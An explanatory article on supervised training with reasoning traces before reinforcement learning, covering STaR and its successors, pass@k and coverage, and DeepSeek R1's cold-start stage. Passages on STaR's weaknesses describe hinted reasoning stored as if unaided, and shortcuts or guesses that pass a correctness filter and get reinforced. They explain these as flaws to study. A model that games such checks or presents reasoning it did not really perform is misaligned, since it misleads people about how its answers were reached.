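# Training on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning: from STaR to current practice

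## From pretraining to reinforcement learning: the stages and the terms

Language models that solve mathematics and programming problems step by step are usually trained in several stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes late. The model attempts problems, an automatic check marks each attempt, and an update makes successful attempts more likely. Between these two stages, developers usually train the model to imitate reasoning traces. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, together with the answer. Traces may come from a stronger model (a teacher), from earlier RL runs, or from the model's own correct answers, as in the 2022 method STaR.

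Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, built a version of this process small enough to follow by hand. Two operations act on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Each problem consists of a string and a sequence of two to four operations. For example, a problem might start from 58213 and apply F, then G, then F. In a correct trace, F gives 82135, G gives 12135, and F gives 21351, which is the answer. A short program checks every intermediate string and the final one.

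Qu first taught Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, each operation on its own. The model then carried out F and G without error in isolation, but it had no successes in 64 attempts at each of 150 mixed problems. After 150 RL updates, its success rate was still zero. Qu also trained the same model for one pass on 100 examples of mixed sequences before RL. This raised its success rate on a single attempt to 6.4%, and the same RL procedure then raised it to 45%. With 300 examples, the rate was 75% before RL and 99% after. RL had no successes to reward in the first case, and a modest amount of imitation supplied them. Real mathematics has no comparable list of operations, so these figures are a poor guide to how many traces a larger model would need, but training on traces before RL relies on the same mechanism.

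### Imitation and reward

A policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a problem. The model generates a response one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the problem and the preceding tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's parameters so that a fixed set of example responses becomes more probable. For a trace of T tokens the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

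L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

where p₁ is the probability that the policy gives to the first token of the trace, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, write the loss this way and average it over the dataset. Suppose a trace has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. In natural logarithms its loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.10. About three quarters of that comes from the one unlikely token, and training pushes hardest there. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. Correctness enters only through the choice of traces.

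Pretraining uses the same loss. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretraining, mid-training and SFT differ in their data and in which tokens count toward the loss. SFT usually gives the problem's tokens a weight of zero, so the model learns to write the response and not the problem. The borders between these stages are therefore conventions about data, which partly explains why authors draw them in different places.

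RL with verifiable rewards works on text that the policy has just produced. The policy samples a group of responses to one problem, called rollouts, and an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known final answer, gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. Training aims to raise the average reward. To decide how strongly each rollout should count, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, subtract the group's mean reward, the group baseline, from the rollout's own:

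Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, N is the number of rollouts, and Aᵢ is the rollout's advantage. If one rollout in 16 is correct, the mean reward is 1/16. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 15/16 and each wrong one gets −1/16. The update raises the log-probability of the correct rollout and lowers that of the others, in proportion to their advantages.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used RL algorithm, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group just described, this turns 15/16 into about 3.9. Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the division gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. A lone success on a hard problem therefore gets more weight, as does a lone failure on an easy one.

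Rollouts are on-policy data because they come from the current version of the model being trained. Traces from a teacher or an older version of the model are off-policy, and the current policy may give them very low probability. A developer without a teacher can still collect correct traces by rejection sampling, which means sampling many responses and keeping those that pass the check. On a problem with success rate p, each correct trace takes 1/p attempts on average, so a success rate of 0.05% requires about 2,000 samples per correct trace.

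### What authors call the stage in between

The term "mid-training" reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). *OctoThinker* defines mid-training as a stage that uses an amount of computation and data between those of pretraining and post-training. Post-training is the usual name for SFT, RL and any other training at the end. About a year later, usage still varied. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the reports on three models and found a different emphasis in each. Mid-training meant adding multilingual and long-document data for phi-3.5, shifting the data mixture in a controlled way for Yi-Lightning, and using a curriculum of selected data with a falling learning rate for OLMo 2.

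In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) write that the term mid-training "lacks a standard definition". Their working definition is a stage that is shorter than pretraining, longer than the final fine-tuning, and keeps some general text in the training data. If the stage uses no general text, they call it continued pretraining.

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at the chipmaker NVIDIA give an example of this larger, earlier stage in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They trained one model on 500 billion tokens between pretraining and SFT. Most of the data was code repositories and records of software changes, and about a tenth was transcripts of AI agents at work. A separate SFT stage of up to 100 billion tokens followed. The distinction between the stages matters to them because they have seen very long SFT reduce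 what a model later gains from RL, so they move much of the learning into the earlier stage and keep SFT short.

Setlur and colleagues use "mid-training" for something far smaller. They use the terms SFT on correct traces, mid-training and continued pretraining interchangeably, and their main experiments use 1,000 hard problems with one correct trace each. Even at 20,000 tokens each, those traces would total 20 million tokens, 1/25,000 of the number in the NVIDIA run. RRV and colleagues likewise apply the term to fine-tuning on a model's own solutions to some 7,000 grade-school mathematics questions. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) apply it to a stage that is itself RL, with partial credit for incomplete solutions. They also use "RL priming" for any procedure that prepares a model for a later RL stage with right-or-wrong rewards.

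Lambert traces the term "cold start" to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model began its post-training with filtered reasoning samples from an earlier RL checkpoint. The term referred to starting RL from little supervised data. "SFT before RL" and "SFT then RL" specify the order of the stages, but not the size of the first stage or the source of its traces.

From here on, mid-training has the broad sense of any training between general pretraining and RL that prepares the model for RL. A cold start is a short SFT stage on reasoning traces directly before RL, and priming means preparing a model for RL with any training method. The base model is the model before the stage under discussion, and it may already have had training beyond pretraining. For example, the Llama model that Setlur and colleagues call their base had already been trained on a large set of another model's traces.

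### Success rates, variety and coverage

The commonest measure of a reasoning model is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. To estimate pass@k, evaluators sample n responses, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k responses that contain no correct one. (If fewer than k of the responses are wrong, no such selection exists and the estimate is 1.) RRV and colleagues take this estimator from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on code-writing models, and average it over problems. With 64 samples of which two are correct, pass@1 comes to 3.1% and pass@8 to 23.6%. The more obvious calculation, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, would give 22.4%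 for pass@8. It is too low on average, whereas the formula with C(n, k) is unbiased.

Pass@1 and pass@k at large k measure different things. One policy might solve every problem in a set half of the time, while another always solves one half of the set and never the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at k = 64 the first scores practically 100% and the second still scores 50%. A training stage that raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at large k unchanged has probably made responses that the model could already sample more likely, without adding new ones. Researchers call this sharpening. In Qu's runs, RL after 100 mixed examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 by 39 points and its pass@64 by 30, which suggests more than sharpening. After 300 examples the gains were 24 and 11 points, which Qu considers consistent with amplification of existing behaviour. That is plausible, but pass@64 was already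 89% before RL, so it could not have risen by more than 11 points.

Token entropy measures variety one token at a time. At each position the model assigns probabilities q₁, q₂, … to the possible next tokens, and the entropy of that distribution is −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …). Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one of the two has a probability of 99.9%, the entropy falls to about 0.008. Researchers usually report the average over all positions in a set of responses. This average takes little compute to track during training, but it is an indirect guide to whether a model tries different methods, because a policy can vary its wording and still approach every problem in the same way.

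Coverage, the quantity that matters most for what follows, is how much probability a policy gives to responses that earn reward, across the problems of interest. Xiang and colleagues treat it as the main limit on RL with right-or-wrong rewards, because a policy that gives very little probability to useful lines of reasoning will produce few correct rollouts however long it samples. Nobody can add up the probability of every correct response to a problem, so they measure pass@k instead. Song and colleagues call pass@16 "coverage". Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define coverage formally in *The Coverage Principle*, and a later section returns to their definition.

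The stand-in can be too generous, since 64 random guesses at a four-option question will almost certainly include the right one. It can also miss rare successes. Qu taught Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, the two string operations separately, and the model then failed all 64 attempts on every one of the 150 test problems, just as Qwen3-1.7B had. Yet RL raised its pass@1 to 48%. This was possible because, according to the training logs, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before RL began. A pass@64 of zero on a test set therefore does not prove that RL will find nothing to reward in training.

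### How often a group carries a learning signal

The policy learns from a group of rollouts only if their rewards differ. If all 16 rollouts fail, the mean reward is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. If all 16 succeed, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. In both cases the rewards contribute nothing to the update, and the computation used to sample the rollouts is wasted.

The chance of at least one success among N independent rollouts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the policy's success rate on the problem. Song and colleagues derive the same expression as the weight that a problem receives in their form of RL. Subtracting p^N, the chance that every rollout succeeds, leaves the chance of a mixed group. For groups of 16 the figures are:

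| Success rate on the problem | All 16 wrong | Mixed | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 99.2% | 0.8% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 50 | 72.4% | 27.6% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 2 | under 0.01% | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |
| 49 in 50 | practically 0% | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| always | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a success rate of 1 in 2,000, more than 99% of groups produce an update of zero. A batch of 128 such problems would contain about one useful group, compared with about 35 at a success rate of 1 in 50. More sampling can close the gap, but a developer would need about 650 rollouts per group instead of 16 to give the harder problems the same 28% chance of a correct answer. Most of the early computation therefore produces no learning. A low success rate need not stop learning for good, as Gemma's run on the string task showed, because each rewarded success makes the next one more likely.

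One common response is to choose problems that suit the model. Lambert reports that many developers run the starting model on each problem several times in advance and keep only the problems it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. At either end of that range, 97% of groups of 16 attempts contain both correct and incorrect answers. The filter makes RL efficient by discarding problems the model cannot yet solve, which are often the ones a developer most wants it to learn.

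Training on traces changes the model itself. It can raise the success rate on hard problems enough for RL to have successful attempts to reward. It can also make the model's samples less varied, which leaves fewer different solutions for RL to find and reinforce.

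## STaR and the methods that train a model on its own correct answers

A developer who has questions with known answers, but no worked solutions, can have the model write them. The model attempts each question, and the developer keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. SFT on those attempts raises the model's success rate in the next round. The best-known version of this loop for language models is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which began as a simple way to get some of the benefit of RL with ordinary fine-tuning tools.

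### Expert iteration in games and formal proofs

The loop comes from work on board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed expert iteration for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board with stones. Their system combines an apprentice, a neural network that picks a move immediately, with an expert, a tree search that plays out thousands of continuations before choosing one. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the search finds a better move for each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those moves. The new apprentice then guides the next search towards promising moves, which improves the expert too. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one.

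The main alternative to expert iteration at the time was the method behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. DeepMind trained a network to predict human moves from 30 million positions, then improved it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient form of RL. Anthony and colleagues started REINFORCE and expert iteration from the same imitation-trained network, and expert iteration reached stronger play sooner. They also noted that imitation followed by RL was already common where the known experts were not strong enough.

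Polu, Han and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) applied expert iteration to language models in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*. Their 774-million-parameter model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In each round, the model searched for proofs of a large set of statements. The researchers added the successful proofs to the training data, removed duplicates, and fine-tuned the same initial model on everything collected so far. Over eight rounds, the success rate of a single search on held-out theorems from Lean's main library rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

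To check whether more sampling alone would have found the same proofs, Polu and colleagues also ran the loop without retraining. They gave both loops computer-generated inequalities at seven levels of difficulty, with sample proofs only for an easy level. At the hardest level, the retrained model proved six of 800 inequalities, and the model without retraining proved none. Six is a small number, but the result shows that training on easier proofs can make harder ones likely enough for a search to find.

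### One round of STaR

Formal proofs need formal statements and a proof checker, and Polu and colleagues also trained their model to estimate how promising an unfinished proof was. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) needs none of these. The paper names expert iteration as its inspiration, but its "expert" is only a check that the model's final answer matches the known one. The method starts from a pretrained model, a set of questions with answers, and about ten examples with written-out reasoning.

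1. The researchers place the worked examples in front of each training question, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. It uses greedy decoding, which means that it takes the most probable token at every position, so each question gets one trace.
2. They keep the traces whose answer matches the known one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they ask again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. If the new trace ends in that answer, they keep it and delete the hint from the training example. They call this step rationalization.
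4. They fine-tune the original pretrained model on both groups of traces.
5. The fine-tuned model writes the traces for the next round, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

One multiple-choice question in the paper asks where people put grapes just before they pay for them. The hinted prompt marks "grocery cart" as "CORRECT". The model then writes that the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and picks the cart. The training example pairs this reasoning with the question without the hint, as if the model had worked out the answer unaided.

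Returning to the original model in step 4 helps prevent overfitting, because only the traces, not the parameters, carry over from one round to the next.

### Why filtering resembles a policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues show that keeping only correct traces approximates RL with a reward of 1 or 0. Let π(o|x) be the probability that the policy gives to response o on problem x, and let R(o) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected reward on the problem is

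J = Σ π(o|x) R(o)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. To raise J, training follows its gradient, the direction in which the parameters should move. Since ∇π equals π ∇log π, the gradient is

∇J = Σ π(o|x) R(o) ∇log π(o|x)

This is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so N samples o₁ to o_N give an estimate:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ R(oᵢ) ∇log π(oᵢ|x)

Every wrong response has R = 0 and adds nothing to the gradient. For a correct response, ∇log π(oᵢ|x) is the direction SFT on it would move the parameters, because the SFT loss is the negative log-probability. One small SFT step on the correct samples is therefore one step of policy-gradient RL.

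When a group contains both correct and wrong rollouts, the group baseline from the previous section gives the wrong ones a negative weight, while filtering gives them zero weight. The expected update has the same direction in both cases. When every rollout in a group is correct, the group has no effect with the baseline, but filtered SFT still trains on all of them. This extra training would cancel out with unlimited samples, because the average of ∇log π over everything the policy might write is zero. With only a few traces it doesn't cancel out, and the model drifts towards the particular solutions in the set.

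STaR departs from the formula in two ways. First, it uses greedy decoding, which removes the randomness of sampling but biases the estimate. A question that the model solves on 40% of random attempts counts either in full or not at all, depending on whether the greedy trace reaches the correct answer, and other correct solutions never enter the data. Second, STaR takes many gradient steps on one batch, although the formula holds only for traces from the current policy. From the second round on, the traces are off-policy even at the first step, because the previous round's model generated them and training restarts from the original model.

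*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) justifies the loop differently, as expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first step forms a target distribution proportional to π(o|x) R(o), which is the old policy restricted to its correct responses. The second fits the model to that target as closely as possible. This normally takes many gradient steps, so repeated steps are no longer a deviation. If both steps are exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of success never falls. In practice the developer has a few dozen samples per problem instead of the full target, and the guarantee does not protect against overfitting to them.

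### What the hint changes

Without a hint, the model draws its reasoning r from p(r|x), the distribution given the question alone. Rationalization aims at p(r|x,y), the distribution given the question and the correct answer y. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(r|x,y) = p(r|x) p(y|x,r) / p(y|x)

If the hinted model followed this rule exactly, its traces would be the same as those the developer would get by sampling without a hint and discarding every failure. On hard questions, one hinted sample would replace a long run of failures.

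A real model with the answer in its prompt does not compute this distribution. It can write towards the given answer, and may produce reasoning that it would almost never produce without the hint. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe the hinted model as an off-policy source of traces for the same reward. The usual correction would weight each trace by the ratio of its probability without the hint to its probability with it, but STaR weights all kept traces equally. The filter is also weaker here, because the model can copy the correct answer from the prompt. Singh and colleagues left rationalization out of their method after preliminary experiments in which it produced many more traces with correct answers but wrong reasoning.

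### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The test datasets included CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, which has grade-school math word problems.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
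| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

STaR's best result on CommonsenseQA nearly equalled the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. Part of the gain came from including worked examples in the prompts during fine-tuning. When the researchers left them out, STaR without rationalization scored 60.9%, barely above training on answers alone. On GSM8K, rationalization made little difference and supplied traces for only 0.5% of the training problems.

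The effect of hints is easiest to see in addition, where the model wrote out each column and carry. Before training, it solved fewer than 1% of two-digit addition problems. One round of training with hints (rationalization) raised this to 32%, and the model then learned to add numbers of several lengths at once. Without hints, it generally had to master one length before making progress on the next. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on numbers of one to five digits was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning.

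These scores are now of historical interest, but the procedure and its weaknesses have lasted. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured 77% on GSM8K for Qwen-3-1.7B before any such training, and that model has less than a third of GPT-J's parameters.

### Where the loop breaks down

As in RL, questions on which every attempt fails contribute nothing, so the model stops improving once it has learned from all the questions it can solve. Hints produce more traces, but the filter on those traces is weaker.

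A correct answer can also follow from bad reasoning. A random guess passes the filter 20% of the time on a five-option question and 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Some of the kept CommonsenseQA traces merely assert that the chosen answer has the property the question asks about. Zelikman and colleagues leave filtering out such traces as an open problem.

The STaR paper also tested random sampling as a replacement for hints. A higher temperature, the setting that flattens the next-token probabilities, gives more varied attempts and should solve more questions. But at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, the resulting models were consistently worse than those from STaR without hints. More of the kept traces reached the right answer by luck, and in arithmetic the written columns degenerated into meaningless text. Later groups sampled at 0.7 and gained from it, probably more because their base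 models were stronger than because their questions had answers that were harder to guess. The sum of two five-digit numbers is also hard to guess, and sampling still hurt STaR's arithmetic results.

GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start the loop even on addition. Its success rate with worked examples in the prompt was no better than chance. *RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses the requirement that a model start out better than chance, using a simplified version of STaR. In this version, reasoning takes a fixed number of steps, each step depends only on the one before, there are no hints, and the retrained model reproduces the kept traces exactly.

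In a simple example, a problem has two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps cancel out to give the right answer. A model that takes each step correctly 60% of the time gets both right in 36% of attempts and both wrong in 16%. The filter keeps both the correct traces and the lucky ones, in which both steps are wrong. Correct traces make up 36/52, or 69%, of those kept, so the retrained model takes each step correctly 69% of the time. The next two rounds raise this to 84% and 96%, and lucky traces become rare. A model that starts at 50% on both steps stays there, because lucky traces are as common as correct ones. If it starts at 50% on one step and 60% on the other, one round brings both to 60%. The general result has the same form: the model must beat random guessing at every step, or match it at one step and beat it at all the others.

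Wrong steps fade only if they lead to correct answers less often than right steps do. A shortcut that reliably finds the option marked correct on a multiple-choice test would pass the filter, and the loop would reinforce it.

A more recent criticism concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Yeom and colleagues argue that a model trained only on correct traces never learns to recognise a failed one and becomes overconfident. To measure this, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and take the relative probability of "yes" as its confidence. They then group answers by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. After three rounds of STaR on MATH, a set of competition problems, the average gap for Qwen-3-4B grew from 0.093 to 0.273.

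Yeom and colleagues write that STaR consistently worsens calibration, but their results are less uniform. On MATH, the gap hardly changed for Llama-3-8B and shrank slightly for Qwen-3-8B. On GSM8K, even Qwen-3-4B became much better calibrated, and its gap fell from 0.364 to 0.099. So STaR can damage calibration, but a developer would have to measure the effect for each model and task. As a remedy, *EPICAR* proposes keeping the failed attempts and training the model to answer "no" when asked whether they are correct. On MATH, this cut the gap from 0.376 to 0.108 for Llama-3-3B but raised it from 0.101 to 0.297 for Qwen-3-1.7B.

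### Later versions of the loop

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses many random samples per problem instead of STaR's single greedy trace, and one round of training on them instead of several. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned a model on the human solutions in GSM8K and then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They discarded those with wrong answers or faulty calculations, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Fine-tuning on these together with the human solutions raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%.

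The gain depended on how many different solutions the model found. LLaMA-33B produced more correct solutions per problem than the 7B model (88.7 compared with 53.3), but fewer distinct ones (2.78 compared with 5.25), and its accuracy did not improve. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the initial fine-tuning. Keeping duplicate solutions gave no clear benefit. Pooling distinct solutions from several models raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%.

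Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed ReST-EM, which combines random sampling with several rounds of training. They drew 32 solutions to each MATH problem and kept at most ten correct ones, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, reached 41.9% on MATH after three rounds. A single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3%, which suggests a modest benefit from letting the improved model write new traces. On APPS, a smaller set of programming problems, test performance fell in the second round while training performance kept rising.

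Two other results from Singh and colleagues are relevant to preparing a model for RL. Model-written solutions were better training material than human-written ones, even with one solution per question, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would write anyway. Pass@k also rose at every k they measured, with the largest gain at k = 1, so a few rounds of training improved a strong model's single answers without shrinking the set of problems it could solve in many attempts.

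*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also used the incorrect solutions, training a second model, the verifier, on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. It trained the verifier with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the other. At test time the verifier picks the best of 64 candidate answers. This raised accuracy on mathematics and code by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier self-training and verification methods. The model that writes the solutions still learned only from correct ones. Also using the verifier to select the solution-writing model's training data gave no substantial gain on a set of Python problems.

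*Lean-STaR* (2024) took the idea back to formal proofs by adding an informal written thought before each proof step. It reports a score of 45.4% on a benchmark of competition problems, compared with 43.0% for expert iteration without the thoughts.

*B-STaR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addressed the tendency of these loops to stall after three to five rounds. It trained Mistral-7B on MATH problems for nine rounds and tracked exploration, the model's ability to find varied correct solutions. The share of distinct equations among the model's correct answers fell steeply. The chance of finding several different correct solutions in a fixed number of samples rose at first and then declined, and by the end the chance of finding even one was close to that of plain SFT. Pass@1 stayed well above SFT. Scoring the individual steps as well as the final answer preserved more variety.

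To fix this, they choose a new sampling temperature and a new threshold for accepting solutions in every round. They test settings on a small part of the training set and pick those that yield many correct solutions and few wrong ones. With this adjustment, pass@32 kept rising during training.

These methods also differ in which model each training round starts from. According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), STaR, V-STaR and ReST-EM restart from the base model, while B-STaR and Lean-STaR continue from the model produced by the previous round. Singh and colleagues compared the two options on code and found similar accuracy on the training task, but restarting gave clearly better results on a different benchmark. Zeng and colleagues object that restarting becomes impractical with large datasets and that continuing is closer to RL.

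### From a substitute for RL to a preparation for it

In 2023 and 2024, researchers argued for these loops largely on practical grounds. Singh and colleagues argued that online RL, which alternates constantly between sampling and updating, took too much compute for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Zeng and colleagues preferred the SFT loss because more sophisticated RL losses could be unstable at scale. But they also pointed out that the two approaches differ little, because filtered SFT becomes an online learning algorithm if the rounds are short and the optimiser keeps its internal state between them.

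Reinforced fine-tuning (ReFT), from the 2024 paper *ReFT*, applies SFT and then RL to the same problems. The SFT stage is a short warm-up in which the model imitates one annotated worked solution per problem. The RL stage uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can move the policy. During RL, the model samples many solutions of its own to each problem and is rewarded for correct answers. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ReFT scored significantly higher than SFT alone without additional training data.

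ReFT first tried DPO, using pairs of solutions sampled once from the warmed-up model. On GSM8K, this did no better than training offline on the model's own solutions. ReFT settled on PPO because PPO keeps generating new solutions as the policy changes and can use a check of the final answer directly as the reward.

In this arrangement, SFT only has to make the model accurate enough for RL to find correct answers to reward, whereas in STaR it has to bring the model to its final accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues cite ReFT for the point that finding successful solutions is a hard exploration problem, and that RL struggles unless some SFT comes first. The SFT warm-up also continues to influence the model during RL, because the usual form of PPO for language models, as *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025) describes it, includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the SFT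 model throughout.

Self-training remained an alternative. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* still lists STaR-like training beside PPO, GRPO and DPO as a way to improve a model after SFT, and ranks it as needing the fewest resources of the four. Parts of STaR also proved useful separately. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning in which solutions are still filtered, but a teacher such as GPT-4 writes them instead of the model being trained. DeepSeek's cold start for R1 also used filtered traces, and by 2026 researchers were comparing STaR with more varied self-generated data as preparation for RL.

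The change of purpose also changes what counts as a good result. A developer who stops after the last round of STaR can accept less varied solutions in return for a higher pass@1, but that trade is riskier for one who continues with RL. RL starting from LLaMA-33B, for example, would have had plenty of correct solutions to reward on the model's training problems, but very few different ones.

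## How published training recipes prepare a model for reinforcement learning

In January 2025, DeepSeek released two reasoning models built on the same base model. R1-Zero had no training between pretraining and RL. DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate a few thousand reasoning traces before RL, and several hundred thousand more between two stages of RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made the traces and gives test scores after every stage, which makes R1 the clearest case for judging what imitation added. Later developers still combine imitation with RL, but they get their traces from other sources, use far more of them, and do not always train on them before RL.

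### R1-Zero: RL straight after pretraining

DeepSeek left out SFT because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model's exploration. People who write out a solution tend to omit their checks and false starts, so training on such solutions gives a model few examples of either.

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters. Its prompt included a short instruction to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between fixed markers. Simple rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. In each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and GRPO used the rewards to update the model. Over 10,400 steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million responses.

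R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition. Taking the most common of 16 answers gave 86.7%. The responses also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was rare for most of the run, then spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek treats this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different points in training. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at about step 8,200, which may explain part of the change.

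R1-Zero could learn without a cold start because its base model already solved some problems. A problem with a success rate of 15.6%, the base model's average, yields at least one correct answer in 93% of groups of 16 attempts, though there may be many problems that the base model never solves. Qu's small model never solved a mixed string problem, so RL had no correct answers to reward. DeepSeek credits the base model's ability to pretraining, which included a great deal of mathematics and code and, by DeepSeek's own account, a significant volume of reasoning traces. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a strong base model doesn't need a separate imitation stage, but much weaker evidence that RL can work without any examples of reasoning.

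### How DeepSeek made R1's cold-start traces

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one trace. After reasoning, the model gave only the final answer, without explaining it. DeepSeek calls its motive for adding a cold start "primarily product-driven". It wanted reasoning that users could follow, in the language of their question. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, DeepSeek also gave the technical reason that a cold start would avoid an unstable early phase of RL.

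To produce the initial traces, DeepSeek collected thousands of questions and sampled several responses to each from R1-Zero at a temperature of 1.0. It kept responses with a correct final answer and a readable format. It used software to compare mathematical expressions and applied rules to detect repetition and mixed languages. Checking programming answers took more work because the competition sites do not publish their test cases. For about 7,700 problems, DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated test inputs. It used known correct solutions to remove invalid tests, then chose tests that known incorrect solutions failed.

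Human annotators then rewrote some traces in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek used these as examples to prompt a language model to rewrite more traces in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, translated the reasoning into the language of the question and added a short worked solution, which it was told to write using only steps from the trace. DeepSeek-V3 also wrote brief traces for sums as easy as 1 + 1, so that the model being trained would have examples of short reasoning too.

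The finished traces are in the first person. R1 often writes "I", while R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or used no pronoun. DeepSeek reports that users find this style more engaging, but warns that it may also lead them to trust the model too much.

Sources disagree about the size of the set. Lambert's textbook gives more than 100,000 samples, but DeepSeek's own account is better evidence. DeepSeek describes the set as "a small amount" of data and counts the examples in thousands. It sampled several traces per question, so there could be more traces than questions, but it also attributes a drop in R1's reasoning scores to the set's limited size. At the average length of R1's later training examples, 10,000 traces would come to about 54 million tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining.

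R1 does not test DeepSeek's original suspicion about human reasoning, because the content of its cold-start traces came from R1-Zero, including the checking and backtracking that human solutions leave out. People and DeepSeek-V3 mostly changed the wording. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same base model on ordinary human solutions and then train it with the same RL.

### What each stage did to R1's scores

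The scores below cover competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), competitive programming (Codeforces rating) and following formatting instructions (IF-Eval).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1444 | 46.6% |
| R1 after the cold start | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1534 | 71.7% |
| after the first RL stage | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1687 | 72.0% |
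| after the second SFT stage | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1746 | 78.1% |
| after the second RL stage (final R1) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2029 | 83.3% |

Training the base model to imitate a few thousand traces raised its AIME score from about 16% to 59%. This gain was more than two thirds of the improvement that R1-Zero made over its whole RL run, and it was possible only because that run had already taken place.

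After the first RL stage, R1 was still slightly behind R1-Zero in mathematics. The final R1 led by 1.9 points on AIME, which is about half a problem. It never caught up on GPQA Diamond, and it scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, compared with 88.1% for R1-Zero. R1's clearest gains over R1-Zero were in programming, following instructions and writing that users prefer, which fits DeepSeek's description of the cold start as a product decision.

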